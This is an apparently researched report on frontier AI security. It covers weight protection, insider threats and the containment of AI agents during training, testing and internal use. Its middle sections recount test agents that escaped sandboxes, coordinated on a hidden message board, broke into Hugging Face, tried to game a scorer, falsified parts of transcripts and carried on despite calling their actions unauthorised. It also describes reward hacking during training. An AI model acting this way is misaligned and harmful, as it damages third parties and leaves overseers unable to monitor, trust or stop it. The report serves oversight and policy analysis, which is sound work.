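| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 specialists, several years, up to $1 billion | A network cut off from the outside world, supervision of everyone with access, very few trusted suppliers |

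RAND's wording is more cautious at higher security levels. It says a system at level 1 or 3 can "likely" thwart its attackers, but that a company at level 5 "could plausibly" claim to do so.

Reducing the number of people with access to the weights is one of the most important and most disputed measures at level 3. Some of the experts RAND consulted insisted that weights cannot be secure unless that number falls to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or unworkable. To ease this conflict, RAND proposes letting staff work with a model through narrow software that runs their experiments but makes it hard to copy the weights. A second person must also approve the most sensitive actions, so one dishonest employee or one stolen password is not enough to carry them out.

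Limits on outgoing data are meant to slow theft by exploiting the large size of the weights. Suppose the weights take up 2 terabytes and an average 1,000-word answer takes up 6 kilobytes. A company that sends out a million answers a day could set a hardware limit of 6 gigabytes a day, and a thief who used the entire limit would need 333 days to copy the weights. At 100 million answers a day, the limit would have to rise to 600 gigabytes, and the theft would take just over three days. These figures are invented, but they may help explain why RAND's experts disagreed about the measure. Some considered it extremely useful and nearly free of side effects, while others said it would not work and would badly hamper legitimate use.

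Hardware protection defends against an attacker who already controls the computer running the model. In confidential computing, the processor decrypts the weights only inside a protected area, so even the machine's administrator cannot read them. In 2024 RAND called this a major improvement that was not yet ready for production. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for level 5, still found gaps. For example, Nvidia's Blackwell chips depend on a separate main processor for some of the protection, and commercial designs do not try to resist an attacker with physical access to the chip.

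RAND also calls for two independent layers of security at level 3, four at level 4 and eight at level 5. Extra layers add little protection if they share a weakness. Strength in one area also does not make up for a gap in another. RAND listed 38 ways to get at weights, including bribery, wiretaps and armed break-ins, and an attacker who found an unguarded second copy would not need to get past the defences around the first.

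The levels rest on the judgement of some 30 experts, who largely agreed about levels 1 and 2 but not about the highest levels. Their opinions ranged from the view that level 3 measures would stop anyone to the view that no defence would seriously hinder the strongest states. States keep their best operations secret, so outsiders have little evidence to settle the disagreement.

### Which levels companies meet

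In the talk *Security*, a leader of the SL5 Task Force, the non-profit group behind the draft standard, said that frontier companies do not publicly state which RAND level they meet. Outsiders have offered estimates. In early 2024, Ladish's "informed guess" was that most companies were between levels 2 and 3. *Closing the AI Security Gap* put frontier companies broadly at level 3 in 2026, which would mean they can disrupt attacks by criminal groups and insiders but not by states.

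Some companies may not reach even level 3. The speaker in *Security* said that developers sometimes still kept weights on researchers' own hardware and laptops, though this was likely to become rarer. RAND's benchmark rules this out at level 2, so a company that allows it falls short of that level on this point, however advanced its other defences are.

The companies' own claims are narrower and harder to compare. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI have said that their most capable models might help extremists to make biological weapons, and that their security would stop such people from stealing the weights. They did not claim that it would stop states. The essay *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* questioned even the claim about extremists, partly because some of the companies did not say that they could withstand hacker groups. A version of Google DeepMind's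 safety framework recommended defences at roughly levels 2 to 4 on RAND's scale, depending on what a model can do, but the company did not promise to reach those levels.

Few of these claims have been independently checked. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that company safety frameworks had become more complete but sometimes lacked genuinely independent audits. Secrecy is partly justified, because publishing the details of a company's defences would help an attacker. An auditor could inspect the defences in confidence and publish only the security level reached, which would let outsiders compare companies without revealing much about their defences.

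### How long the highest level would take

RAND judged in 2024 that no company could yet reach level 5. A company would first have to develop some of the necessary equipment, and would probably need help from national security agencies. Ladish, drawing on RAND's work, said that the research might take up to five years. He guessed that the whole effort would cost about a third of an AI company's budget, but said this estimate was not well calibrated.

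The SL5 Task Force, founded in March 2025, wants that by 2028 or 2029 frontier companies could reach level 5 within six months of deciding to do so. That target date fits Ladish's five years, counted from early 2024, but the two dates are not independent evidence, because the Task Force took its definition of level 5 from RAND and Ladish had discussed the subject with RAND's authors.

Thiergart and colleagues therefore concentrated on what a company must start years ahead, such as shielded buildings, specialised chips and a trained security staff. Their design puts the weights in "enclaves", each inside a single building, with a physical limit on how much data can leave. Staff would have to move anything larger on encrypted drives. This could prevent companies from training one model across several distant sites, which some may want to do. The draft also leaves research problems open, since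 nobody can yet reliably detect training data that an attacker has poisoned, and the drafters do not know whether any long-distance network link can withstand an attack by a leading state.

The target date matters because of what companies hope to build by then. Thiergart and colleagues were mainly considering a company close to automating AI research, and OpenAI expects to have automated researchers by 2028. A state might want such a system more than any model now on sale. If the system is ready on schedule but the defences are a year late, the company will have to either delay its work or run the system with protection it knows is inadequate. The think tank IFP sees this as a problem for the country as well as the companies, and has proposed a national sprint to level 5.

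### Insider threats

An insider already has access that an outside attacker would have to gain. RAND's security levels cover insiders only from level 3 upwards, and the 2024 report calls insiders one of the biggest risks to a company at level 2. Insider theft normally has four stages, and a company can intervene at each.

Some insiders steal or leak secrets on their own, because of a grievance or for money. Others are recruited by somebody else, who may have bribed or blackmailed them, or sent them to apply for the job. An employee can also leak a secret without meaning to, for example when a friendly stranger at a conference asks the right questions. In RAND's work on research secrets, experts consistently ranked human approaches like these as the most serious threat. Across industries, employees cause more security incidents by mistake than by malice, so training helps even where nobody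 is disloyal.

Next, the insider needs access to something worth taking. A company can grant access only for a particular task and withdraw it afterwards. It can also divide research into compartments, so that each person learns only part of what the company knows. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend informal need-to-know rules at level 2, formal lists of authorised staff at level 3 and encryption between compartments at level 4. At level 5, nobody may belong to two of the most sensitive compartments. This would limit what a planted agent could steal, but it would also make research less open and slower, because researchers often make progress by combining ideas from different projects.

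The same limits also work against outsiders who pose as staff. In 2022, Lapsus$, a loose group of young hackers, tricked its way into the chip designer Nvidia and took source code and 71,000 employee usernames and passwords. According to Ladish, the group did this without advanced hacking tools.

The insider must then get the material out. Copying terabytes of weights takes time and leaves traces, and a company can make it harder by banning removable drives and capping outgoing data. At level 4, guards search people leaving secure rooms, but a search cannot detect research secrets that someone has memorised. The main protection for those secrets is compartments, together with agreements that bind people after they leave the company.

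If other protections fail, the last chance is to detect the theft or leak. Monitoring software can learn what each employee normally does and raise an alarm when that changes, such as when an engineer who runs small tests begins reading large parts of the weight storage at night. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also list some old methods from banking and espionage. During compulsory holidays, someone else has to do the absent person's job and may notice something odd. A "canary trap" gives different people slightly different false details, so that a leaked version points to its source. At level 4, RAND also wants a company's own testers to try to steal the weights, to check whether the alarms go off.

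It is hard to judge how well these measures work. Companies seldom report insider cases for fear of damaging their reputation, so the known cases are probably a poor sample. Heavy surveillance can backfire if it makes staff distrust the company, because colleagues are often the first to notice that someone is in trouble and may then keep it to themselves. A company may catch more problems by making it normal to ask for help on a colleague's behalf than by recording every keystroke.

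The draft standard counts an AI model that tries to copy itself out of the company as another kind of insider but does not yet include measures specific to that danger.

### Vetting and the field-wide agenda

A company can vet people to try to avoid hiring a thief or promoting one into a sensitive post. Thiergart and colleagues propose five tiers of vetting, based on how close a person's work comes to the protected models. The lowest tier involves basic checks, while for the top two, investigators interview the candidate and the candidate's referees and verify what they say. Only people in the highest tier may enter the most sensitive rooms without an escort, and even they must go in pairs. Thiergart and colleagues call this the strongest approximation of a government clearance that a private company can manage, but they are not sure it is strong enough.

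Vetting also creates sensitive records that could be stolen. The US government asks applicants for security clearances about their debts, romantic relationships and foreign contacts, all of which would be useful to a blackmailer. Ladish recalled that Chinese state hackers took 22 million records of this kind from the government. An AI company that collected similar files on its researchers would have to guard them about as carefully as its weights, because whoever stole them would know which researchers to approach.

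For *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), more than 20 experts from industry, government and civil society ranked what the whole field should do next. One proposal was for governments to support the vetting and monitoring of private-sector staff with access to sensitive AI systems. It came tenth for cost-effectiveness, which combined importance with the effort required and how much of the work others were already doing. It did not make the top ten for importance, which is surprising given how highly RAND's experts rated the human threat.

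The experts ranked a national policy for deterring states from stealing or sabotaging AI systems as most important. Confidential computing came fourth, methods for auditing companies seventh, and a tamper-resistant hardware module for weights eighth. None of these four made the top ten for cost-effectiveness, presumably because they are hard to carry out. Sharing information about threats and incidents ranked second for importance and sixth for cost-effectiveness. A company that learns how attackers got into a rival can fix the same weakness before they exploit it again, but only if the rival is willing to admit what happened.

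The ranking reflects a small group's opinions, and three of its authors work for Irregular, a company that sells security testing and audits to AI developers. Two of the three co-founded the company and own shares in it. Gekker and colleagues disclosed these ties and had RAND's independent reviewers look for signs of bias. The proposals for audits and expert attack testing may well be sound, but they would also expand Irregular's market.

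### Anthropic's two leaks of March 2026

In March 2026, Fortune reported that Anthropic had mistakenly left nearly 3,000 files publicly accessible. They included a draft blog post about an unreleased model, known internally as Mythos and Capybara, which the company believed posed unprecedented cybersecurity risks. Days later, Anthropic accidentally published about 500,000 lines of source code for Claude Code, its programming tool (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool's source code*).

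Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* explains how the second leak happened. Anthropic sent a routine update of Claude Code to a public registry where developers download software. Someone had accidentally included a file meant for internal debugging, which pointed to an archive of the full source code on Anthropic's cloud storage. A member of the public quickly found it, and within hours developers had posted copies on GitHub.

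If that account is right, there were two mistakes. The update included the debugging file, and anyone could open the archive that the file pointed to. Avoiding either mistake would have kept the code private.

Anthropic said the leak was a packaging problem caused by human error, not a security breach. It said that no sensitive customer data or credentials had been exposed and that it was taking steps to prevent another leak. Roy Paz, a researcher at the security company LayerX, thought that somebody had bypassed the normal release safeguards, and that Anthropic seemed to lack the series of checks usual at large companies. Anthropic denied that anyone had bypassed its safeguards.

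The denial does not help the company much, because if staff followed the normal procedure, that procedure let half a million lines of internal code through. An early version of Claude Code had already exposed its source in February 2025, and whatever Anthropic changed after that did not prevent a second leak 13 months later.

The leaked code gave competitors a detailed view of the software that surrounds the model and tells it how to use tools. It also revealed dozens of features that Anthropic had built but not released. Outside developers had already reverse-engineered Claude Code, so some of the damage predated the leak. Paz worried more that details of Anthropic's internal systems could help skilled attackers find ways around its safeguards.

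The leak did not expose any weights, and it is weak evidence about how well Anthropic protects them. Staff routinely send Claude Code to a public registry, but they have no reason to send the weights there. At 40 characters a line, the leaked code would come to about 20 megabytes, which an engineer could easily overlook in an update. An engineer could hardly overlook 2 terabytes of weights, which would be 100,000 times larger. Nobody stole the code, so the leak also did not test whether Anthropic would notice a thief.

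The leaks still matter for security. RAND lists misconfigured systems among the ways to steal weights, and its later report found that even amateurs can exploit them. Leaving an archive open to anyone is an error of that type, and somebody could make the same error with storage that holds something more dangerous. The leaks bear more directly on research secrets. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues include the software around a model among the techniques that a company may want to protect, and Anthropic leaked a version of that software twice.

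In its policy proposals, Anthropic treats theft of weights as far more serious than a publishing error. Its June 2026 framework for legislation would class the unauthorised removal of a powerful model's weights, or malicious changes to them, as a critical safety incident (Anthropic, 2026). Neither of the March leaks would meet that description.

An incident in April 2026 came closer to weight theft. *Closing the AI Security Gap* reports that an unauthorised group used access Anthropic had given to a contractor to reach Mythos Preview, a version of the model from the leaked draft, on the day it launched to a limited set of users. Anthropic could still shut the group out, which it could not have done if they had copied the weights. But the group had got past a restriction that Anthropic imposed because of what the model could do in the wrong hands.

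## Containing dangerous models during training and testing

Guarding model weights keeps people from stealing a model. During training and testing, a company must also keep the model from getting into other people's computers, often while some of the usual safeguards are switched off.

### Why companies test models with safeguards reduced

A public model usually has several protections. Filters called classifiers block dangerous requests, a system prompt tells the model to stay within its task, and in some products a second model reviews risky actions before they take effect. To test hacking ability, a company has to switch off at least the classifiers, because blocking requests would hide how well the model can hack. The company needs an accurate result to decide how strong the safeguards on the released version must be.

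Models still in training may also be unsafe because they may not have completed their safety and alignment training, as OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* points out.

Without these protections, the company depends on the sandbox, on monitoring, and on staff who can judge when to stop. The missing protections can make a large difference. After the Hugging Face breach of July 2026, OpenAI measured how often its models attacked computer systems outside their task. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the rate could fall more than a hundredfold when a model ran with the public ChatGPT's software and system prompt.

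Some safeguards can stay on without spoiling a test. A monitor that raises an alarm but blocks nothing leaves the model's score unchanged. An instruction to leave other companies' computers alone should not make the model worse at attacking its practice target, although it would make the test less like a real attack by criminals.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires the company to reduce a model's risks before deployment once the model's capabilities reach a level called High, but it requires the company to reduce risks during development only at the next level, Critical. OpenAI first concluded on 7 August, more than three weeks after the breach, that a model might have reached the Critical level in cybersecurity.

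### The warnings before the breach

The breach began in ExploitGym, a set of 898 cybersecurity tasks. In each task, an agent has to exploit a software flaw to retrieve hidden data called a flag. OpenAI was testing several models, mainly GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model that it did not plan to release. It ran tens of thousands of agents in separate sandboxes, which were supposed to stop them from accessing the internet or communicating with one another.

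Agents had been bypassing both restrictions since May, first during training. OpenAI's technical report on the incident shows that staff or monitoring systems detected signs of trouble three times before the attack.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | Who noticed | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | Left messages for one another and reached the internet during training | An internal team | Did not bring it to the attention of those who led the July response |
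| 27 June | Probed OpenAI's research network during an ExploitGym run | On-call staff, after a security alert | Let the run continue |
| 4–5 July | Overloaded an internal software service that they had taken over | Incident responders, after an outage and an alert | Took the service offline, rebuilt it and resumed testing on 7 July |

The alert of 27 June was perhaps the best chance to prevent the breach. The responders traced the activity to ExploitGym and found that agents were using the software service as a message board and as a way into the network. They still advised that OpenAI did not need to stop the run. A hacking test produces alerts that look like hacking, so staff may have thought this one was a normal part of the test.

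In early July, the security team treated the problem as a compromised service and repaired it. The leaders of that response did not realise that agents in separate sandboxes were working together, although others in the company had seen the messages weeks earlier. This is a clearer case of structural secrecy than the resignations Barkett and colleagues cite.

### The attack and its discovery

On 8 July, the day after testing resumed, agents got past the repaired controls, reached the internet and set up a new message board. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They ran code on 41 of the units that process its datasets and downloaded four private code repositories.

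Hugging Face later reconstructed about 17,600 actions by the agents. It said they had accessed only five customer datasets, all apparently connected with the tests, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. The blogger Philipp Dubach writes that Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on 13 July. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing who was behind it, and said it had reported the intrusion to law enforcement.

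OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer, to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. It had not yet connected the attack with its own tests. On 19 July, a security alert led OpenAI staff to agents that were taking over part of the company's research infrastructure. The staff began stopping the ExploitGym runs about five and a half hours after the alert. On 20 July, they found Hugging Face passwords and keys among the agents' files, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them after the attack. OpenAI publicly admitted its involvement on 21 July.

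OpenAI took 11 days to notice the July escape and another day to connect it with Hugging Face. Even that detection depended partly on luck, because the alert came from the agents' activity on OpenAI's own network, which played no part in the attack on Hugging Face. If the agents had not been active on that network, OpenAI might have learned of its role from Hugging Face.

Shutting down the research model took even longer. OpenAI's teams reported that all work with that family of models had stopped by 23 July, but the company later found another version and shut it down on 29 July. Keeping track of every copy of a model's weights is normally a measure against theft, but a company also needs to do it to be sure that it has shut down a dangerous model.

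### What the investigations found about the models

OpenAI published its technical report on 26 August. On the same day, two outside organisations, METR and Redwood Research, published their own investigation, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). It found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of these agents later took part in the attack.

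Only a small minority of the agents OpenAI launched used the board, but more than half of those that did joined the attack. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the board's influence, because many of the agents that found it were already looking for ways to cheat. Still, the messages did affect agents' behaviour. One agent wrote in its reasoning that it should not harm real infrastructure, and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as authorisation.

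Most of the participants had tasks that were probably impossible. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely as a solved one to be discussed there. OpenAI could have removed the unsolved tasks, but a company testing a stronger model has good reason to keep tasks that weaker models failed. OpenAI also allowed some agents far more time to reason than its public products do, and agents that reasoned for longer were more likely to end up on the board.

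The attack did not help the agents pass the test. Within hours of setting up the board, they had a way to produce the flag for any task. They concluded from the paper describing ExploitGym that the scoring system would also check how they had obtained the flag. They spent days trying to deceive or tamper with that check, but OpenAI's version of the benchmark did not include it. Wijk and colleagues found that the attack on Hugging Face seemed mainly aimed at learning how the scorer worked, but Hugging Face's investigators thought the agents were after the benchmark's solutions. If Wijk and colleagues are right, hiding the solutions better would not have removed the motive for the attack.

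In the reasoning that OpenAI published, one agent described the attack as "arguably unauthorized" and carried on. A few others refused to take part, and one of them wrote: "This is wild, multi-agent coordination, clearly infrastructure hacking. We should not." This reasoning does not support Fortune's earlier claim, made in July, that the AI did not know it was hacking and was just completing a task (Fortune, 2026).

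This behaviour had developed partly during training. OpenAI reviewed its records and found that cheating and serious cases of unauthorised communication had become more common during a training run that contributed to the research model. Some training tasks were broken or impossible, and agents that solved them by illegitimate means still earned a reward. One agent that was supposed to recreate a piece of software found a way to copy the original instead and scored highly.

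It is hard to divide the blame between the model and the company. The agents chose to attack Hugging Face without being told to. But OpenAI had built the tasks and rewards that taught the model to behave this way, and it did not notice the trend until after the breach. The company says the scale of its training makes it hard to ensure that every task can be solved as intended.

Responsibility for failing to monitor the tests is easier to assign. OpenAI already had systems that read a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, and it used them on many training runs and most internal coding work, but not on these evaluations. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that OpenAI later replayed the recorded activity through its expanded monitoring. In the replay, the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after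 the point where the agents left their sandbox, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face.

The replay probably overstates how well the monitors would catch new kinds of behaviour, because during its investigation OpenAI improved their ability to catch the kinds seen in this incident. The 30 hours would also have helped only if somebody had acted on the alert, which nobody did on 27 June.

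### Test breaches at Anthropic, Meta and Google

Anthropic's models, like OpenAI's, broke into real systems during tests. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that Claude Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model had breached three organisations, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). A malicious software package from Mythos 5 ran on 15 systems. The tests were misconfigured and went back to April, so the public learned of the earliest problems about three months after they occurred.

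An Infosecurity Magazine headline said Claude had "escaped testing", which makes the Anthropic case sound more like the OpenAI breach than it was. OpenAI's agents had to defeat controls, while a model in a misconfigured test may be able to reach real systems without defeating any. It might also mistake a real company's computers for part of the exercise. In such a case, more of the fault would lie with whoever set up the test, and checking the settings carefully beforehand might have been enough to prevent the breach.

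Meta and Google also disclosed test breaches, both involving Irregular, a security-testing contractor whose staff helped write *AI Security Priorities*. These cases complicate the advice that companies should bring in outside testers. An outside tester may be more independent than the developer's own staff, but it needs a powerful model, often with reduced safeguards, and its own sandbox, which adds another place from which a model might escape.

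Both the contractor and the developer can help prevent a breach in a contractor's test, so it is unclear who should be held responsible for one. The contractor sets up the sandbox and is best placed to configure it correctly. The developer decides whether to supply the model and which safeguards to remove. If the model runs on the developer's servers, the developer can also monitor it and cut off access. A contract can specify who pays for damage, but the contractor still has no control over safeguards that only the developer can switch on.

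A sensible division would make the contractor responsible for the test environment and the developer responsible for checking it before handing over access. The developer should also remain answerable to the victim, because it knows most about what the model can do and profits from the results. Otherwise a company could reduce its responsibility for its riskiest tests by paying someone else to run them.

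American law is of little help. Transformer quoted the view that even the Hugging Face breach, which happened in a test that OpenAI ran itself, would apparently not be reportable under state laws in California, New York and Illinois. A breach in a contractor's test might not be reportable either.

### OpenAI's staged safeguards

In August 2026, OpenAI made monitoring compulsory for all training and testing in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that, for the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. On 27 June, staff had let a run continue even after tracing an alert to real activity.

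In September, OpenAI proposed guidelines that included tamper-proof records of what agents do. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines applied only to reinforcement learning, not to internal use or public release. In October, OpenAI described a rebuilt training environment without access to the live internet. Models use an "offline world", a large stored collection of web pages.

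OpenAI's November 2026 arrangement covers all three stages of a model's life. It combines sandboxing, monitoring, alignment and system-level controls, such as software that blocks certain actions. OpenAI varies how much it relies on each measure from stage to stage and requires a safety review before a model moves to the next one.

| Stage | Where OpenAI puts most weight | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Research, including training and testing | Sandboxing and monitoring | Alignment training may be unfinished, and some tests run with safeguards reduced |
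| Internal use | Alignment, system-level controls and live monitoring | Staff connect the model to the internet and to company systems |
| Public release | Protection against misuse and misalignment at scale | Many more people can use the model, some of them with bad intentions |

A strong sandbox suits a model in training, but a model that helps staff with their work needs access to their code and messages. Each connection makes the sandbox less useful, so the company has to rely more on the model's own behaviour and on controls over particular actions. The safety review before internal use is especially important because a mistake would give an unsafe model more access and less containment. People inside OpenAI carry out these reviews.

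OpenAI also built Control Room, a central way to stop research jobs. Every research job that uses agents must have an approved safety case and an identification number. Before the model produces output for a job, the system checks whether the job still has permission to run. Raj (2026) explains in *Stopped in 35 secs* that output stops within 35 seconds once somebody withdraws permission. If Control Room fails, no job gets any output. The check does not depend on each job's own code, which researchers change often and an agent might interfere with.

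The 35 seconds are counted from when a person or a monitoring system orders a stop. On 20 September, a model in training reached the live internet through a configuration error. OpenAI's monitors flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. California alleges in a lawsuit, which no court has yet decided, that the run continued for two hours after detection. If so, a faster switch would have made little difference, because most of the delay came before anyone used the switch.

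Other companies may not follow OpenAI in cutting models off from the internet. Anthropic thinks that complex web research is hard to simulate faithfully offline, and that isolating the training infrastructure would be difficult and expensive, according to Techniques de l'Ingénieur's *OpenAI met sous cloche ses IA les plus avancées*. A model trained only on stored pages might do worse on the live web. It might also first access the live internet during internal use, when the sandbox offers less protection.

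### What outsiders have checked

Outsiders know the July attack itself best. Hugging Face reconstructed the intrusion from its own records, and the credentials it had replaced matched those in OpenAI's files. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI and had access to about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning. They took no payment but accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis.

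OpenAI chose the period the investigators could examine, from 26 June to 13 July, and could remove non-public information from their report. They said OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions except where the report noted it. There was far too much material to read by hand, so they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they described as often unreliable. They also acknowledged that the risk of discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future had influenced some of their judgements during drafting and editing.

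Wijk and colleagues did not investigate OpenAI's conduct, the warnings during training, OpenAI's own investigation or its planned remedies. The public therefore relies mainly on OpenAI's account of who saw the warnings and what they did. Much of that account is unflattering, which makes it more believable, but OpenAI still decided what to include. The security company CrowdStrike helped validate key findings, but it did so as an adviser engaged for OpenAI's response.

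The new safeguards have had less outside scrutiny than the breach. OpenAI itself ran the replay of its monitors, and it used its own models to attack its rebuilt sandboxes. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes that OpenAI has published no independent test results for Control Room, and no figures on how often staff have used it or how many stops followed false alarms. The four organisations to which OpenAI promised deep access in November could examine some of this, but the agreement alone is not evidence that the safeguards work.

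METR has since called for independent investigations into the root causes of such incidents. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, investigators would need to be able to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, search the training data for similar behaviour and interview staff. Interviews would matter most for understanding the company's part in the events of July, since the agents' transcripts cannot show why people let the test of 27 June continue.

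### A management failure or a shared technical problem

Critics can reasonably call the breach a predictable management failure. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI missed and failed to act on several warning signs. The company had suitable monitors but did not run them during a hacking test for which it had already removed other safeguards. It resumed testing two days after discovering that agents had taken over an internal service. OpenAI could have avoided these mistakes without any advance in AI research.

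Others see a technical problem that every major company shares. According to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), AI companies can no longer guarantee that agents will stay inside their test environments, and researchers doubt that better security controls alone will prevent similar incidents. The agents in July exploited flaws that the software's developer had not known about. The September escape happened after OpenAI had strengthened its defences. In October, when OpenAI set its strongest models to attack the rebuilt environment, the findings still included escapes from hardened machines and new routes to the internet.

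According to CyberScoop, OpenAI concluded that the breach was as much a failure of alignment as of security. The evidence about training supports this conclusion, which is also convenient for OpenAI because alignment is an unsolved problem for the whole industry, whereas leaving a monitor off was OpenAI's own decision.

The breaches at other companies are weaker evidence for the technical reading than they first appear, because the problem may be common due to shared bad habits rather than shared technical difficulty. Misconfiguring a test is an ordinary mistake. Several companies made it in the same year, which suggests that the industry failed to improve its testing routines as fast as its models' hacking skills grew.

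OpenAI models escaped in both July and September, so the company had not solved containment. But it took 11 days to notice the first escape and no more than 15 minutes to notice the second, which did far less damage. Much of that improvement came from changes in what OpenAI monitored and whom it alerted. The comparison rests on only two cases and mostly on OpenAI's figures, and the September model may have been less prone to causing harm. Even so, it is fairly good evidence that an organisation can limit the harm from an escape it failed to prevent.

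Containment may get harder as models improve. The monitors depend on honest reasoning and accurate records, and Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. OpenAI says that no such attempt it observed affected the logs its monitors use. Writing about another OpenAI model in July, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz warned in *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems* that a company which keeps patching the latest fault is "sitting on a time bomb". His concern applies here too, because a company learns from patching to recognise failures it has already seen, but a more capable model may fail in a way that nobody has thought to monitor.

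## Overseeing the AI agents that staff use

An engineer at an AI company can now describe a change to the company's software and leave an agent to write the code, run it and fix what breaks. The agent needs access to the company's real systems for this work, so the company cannot simply confine it to a sandbox. Safety then depends on people and monitors detecting a bad change in time to stop or undo it.

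### How much of the work agents do

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in mid-August, agents in the company's research organisation put in 3.1 working days for every working day of human labour. Before June, they had put in less time than people. At the prices OpenAI charges customers, the median researcher was using more than $600 worth of agent work a day, and the heaviest tenth of users more than $7,000.

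These figures measure time and money, not the share of code that agents wrote, and an agent may achieve much less in an hour than a person does. But the ratio limits how closely people can supervise agents. If OpenAI's researchers had spent all day watching agents, each following one at a time, they could have watched about a third of the work.

Agents still need help with harder tasks. Over the previous six months, people stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. That is mildly reassuring, because somebody must have been following the work closely enough to correct it. As agents improve, staff will have less reason to watch their work. Some OpenAI teams used to hold office hours where researchers could bring broken experiments. Attendance has fallen because agents are good at fixing them, and one team has stopped holding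 the sessions. This probably saves time, but experienced engineers may also see fewer of their colleagues' problems.

### How a fault can reach the next model

Agents can affect a new model without directly editing its weights. They write some of the code that runs its training. They may also produce training data, build the tasks and scoring systems used in reinforcement learning, or write the tests used to decide whether the model is safe to use. A fault in any of these can change what the new model learns or hide its flaws, and that model may then work on its successor.

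At OpenAI, a person cleaning up code accidentally flipped the sign of a reward, and the result was obviously wrong. If a scoring system instead gave slightly too much credit for confident wrong answers, the error would be harder to spot because the model would still seem to work.

Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026) warn in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that a misaligned model or a disloyal employee could corrupt the training of later models, and that the damage could compound over time and be hard to detect. Code reviewers have to catch sabotage as well as mistakes, but a saboteur will try to make a harmful change look ordinary.

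Outsiders have little chance to find such problems early, because companies use their strongest models internally before releasing them. OpenAI used GPT-4 in-house for about six months before its launch. Anthropic had Mythos Preview for at least six weeks before announcing it in April 2026.

### Three ways to look for weak points

The most detailed public analysis of this kind of oversight is in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, a June 2026 workshop paper by Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues. They define loss of control inside a company as the point when people can no longer reliably limit, audit, reverse or halt an AI system's changes to code, infrastructure, evaluations or deployment in time to prevent serious harm. By this definition, a company could lose control of a model with no harmful aims because the model works faster than anyone can check.

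The paper does not examine a real company. Carlucci and colleagues pieced together a generic one from documents published by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and from current law. They assumed that it already monitored its agents, had people review code, ran at least some agents in sandboxes and let staff report problems. They then applied three methods from safety engineering:

- Reading published policies for missing responsibilities. For every action in a policy, the analyst asks who carries it out and how that person learns whether it worked. If the policy gives no answer, the analyst records a gap.
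- Tracing unsafe control actions. The analyst lists the orders that people and systems can give, such as "shut down this agent". An order can cause harm if nobody gives it, if somebody gives it when they should not, if it comes too early or too late, or if it lasts for the wrong length of time. The analyst then works out what might lead to each of these.
- Following everyday drift. The analyst assumes that every part of the system works, and asks what happens when several parts slip a little at the same time, each still within its acceptable range.

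Carlucci and colleagues chose these methods instead of estimating probabilities because nobody has a record of catastrophic losses of control to base estimates on. Their results are therefore a list of things that could go wrong, not ranked by likelihood or severity. They acknowledge that other analysts might have produced a different list from the same documents.

### Responsibilities without a named owner

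Reading the policies turned up about 50 gaps or inconsistencies. The published documents are fairly detailed about how companies monitor agents, restrict what they can do and review their code. They give less detail about who sets the rules. For four actions, Carlucci and colleagues found no named owner:

- keeping the policy on what a model may access up to date
- assessing catastrophic risk from internal use and producing the regular summaries that California requires
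- pausing, restricting or rerouting a model when the company loses confidence in it
- reporting safety incidents to the regulator

These are gaps in the public record of a generic company. Real companies may have assigned all four jobs without saying so publicly, as Carlucci and colleagues point out. The lack of disclosure still matters for jobs the law requires, because an outsider who doesn't know who assesses the risk can't easily ask whether that person has the time, information and independence to do it properly.

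Companies describe automatic controls such as access controls, sandboxes, lists of commands that agents may run without asking, and automated tests of security-sensitive code. They do not describe who writes the rules that these controls enforce. If the list of permitted commands grows too long, the control will let dangerous commands through while working as designed. Code reviewers are unlikely to notice, because they judge one change at a time rather than the permissions that have built up over a year.

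Carlucci and colleagues also found that a senior safety officer may approve temporary internal use of a model before a full audit is complete. The published documents do not show whose job it is to end that use if the audit goes badly or never finishes. Carlucci and colleagues go further and report that no named authority can pull the model back. This overstates the imbalance, since their own table gives the same officer the power to "authorise or restrict" how widely the company deploys a model.

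### When a review comes too late

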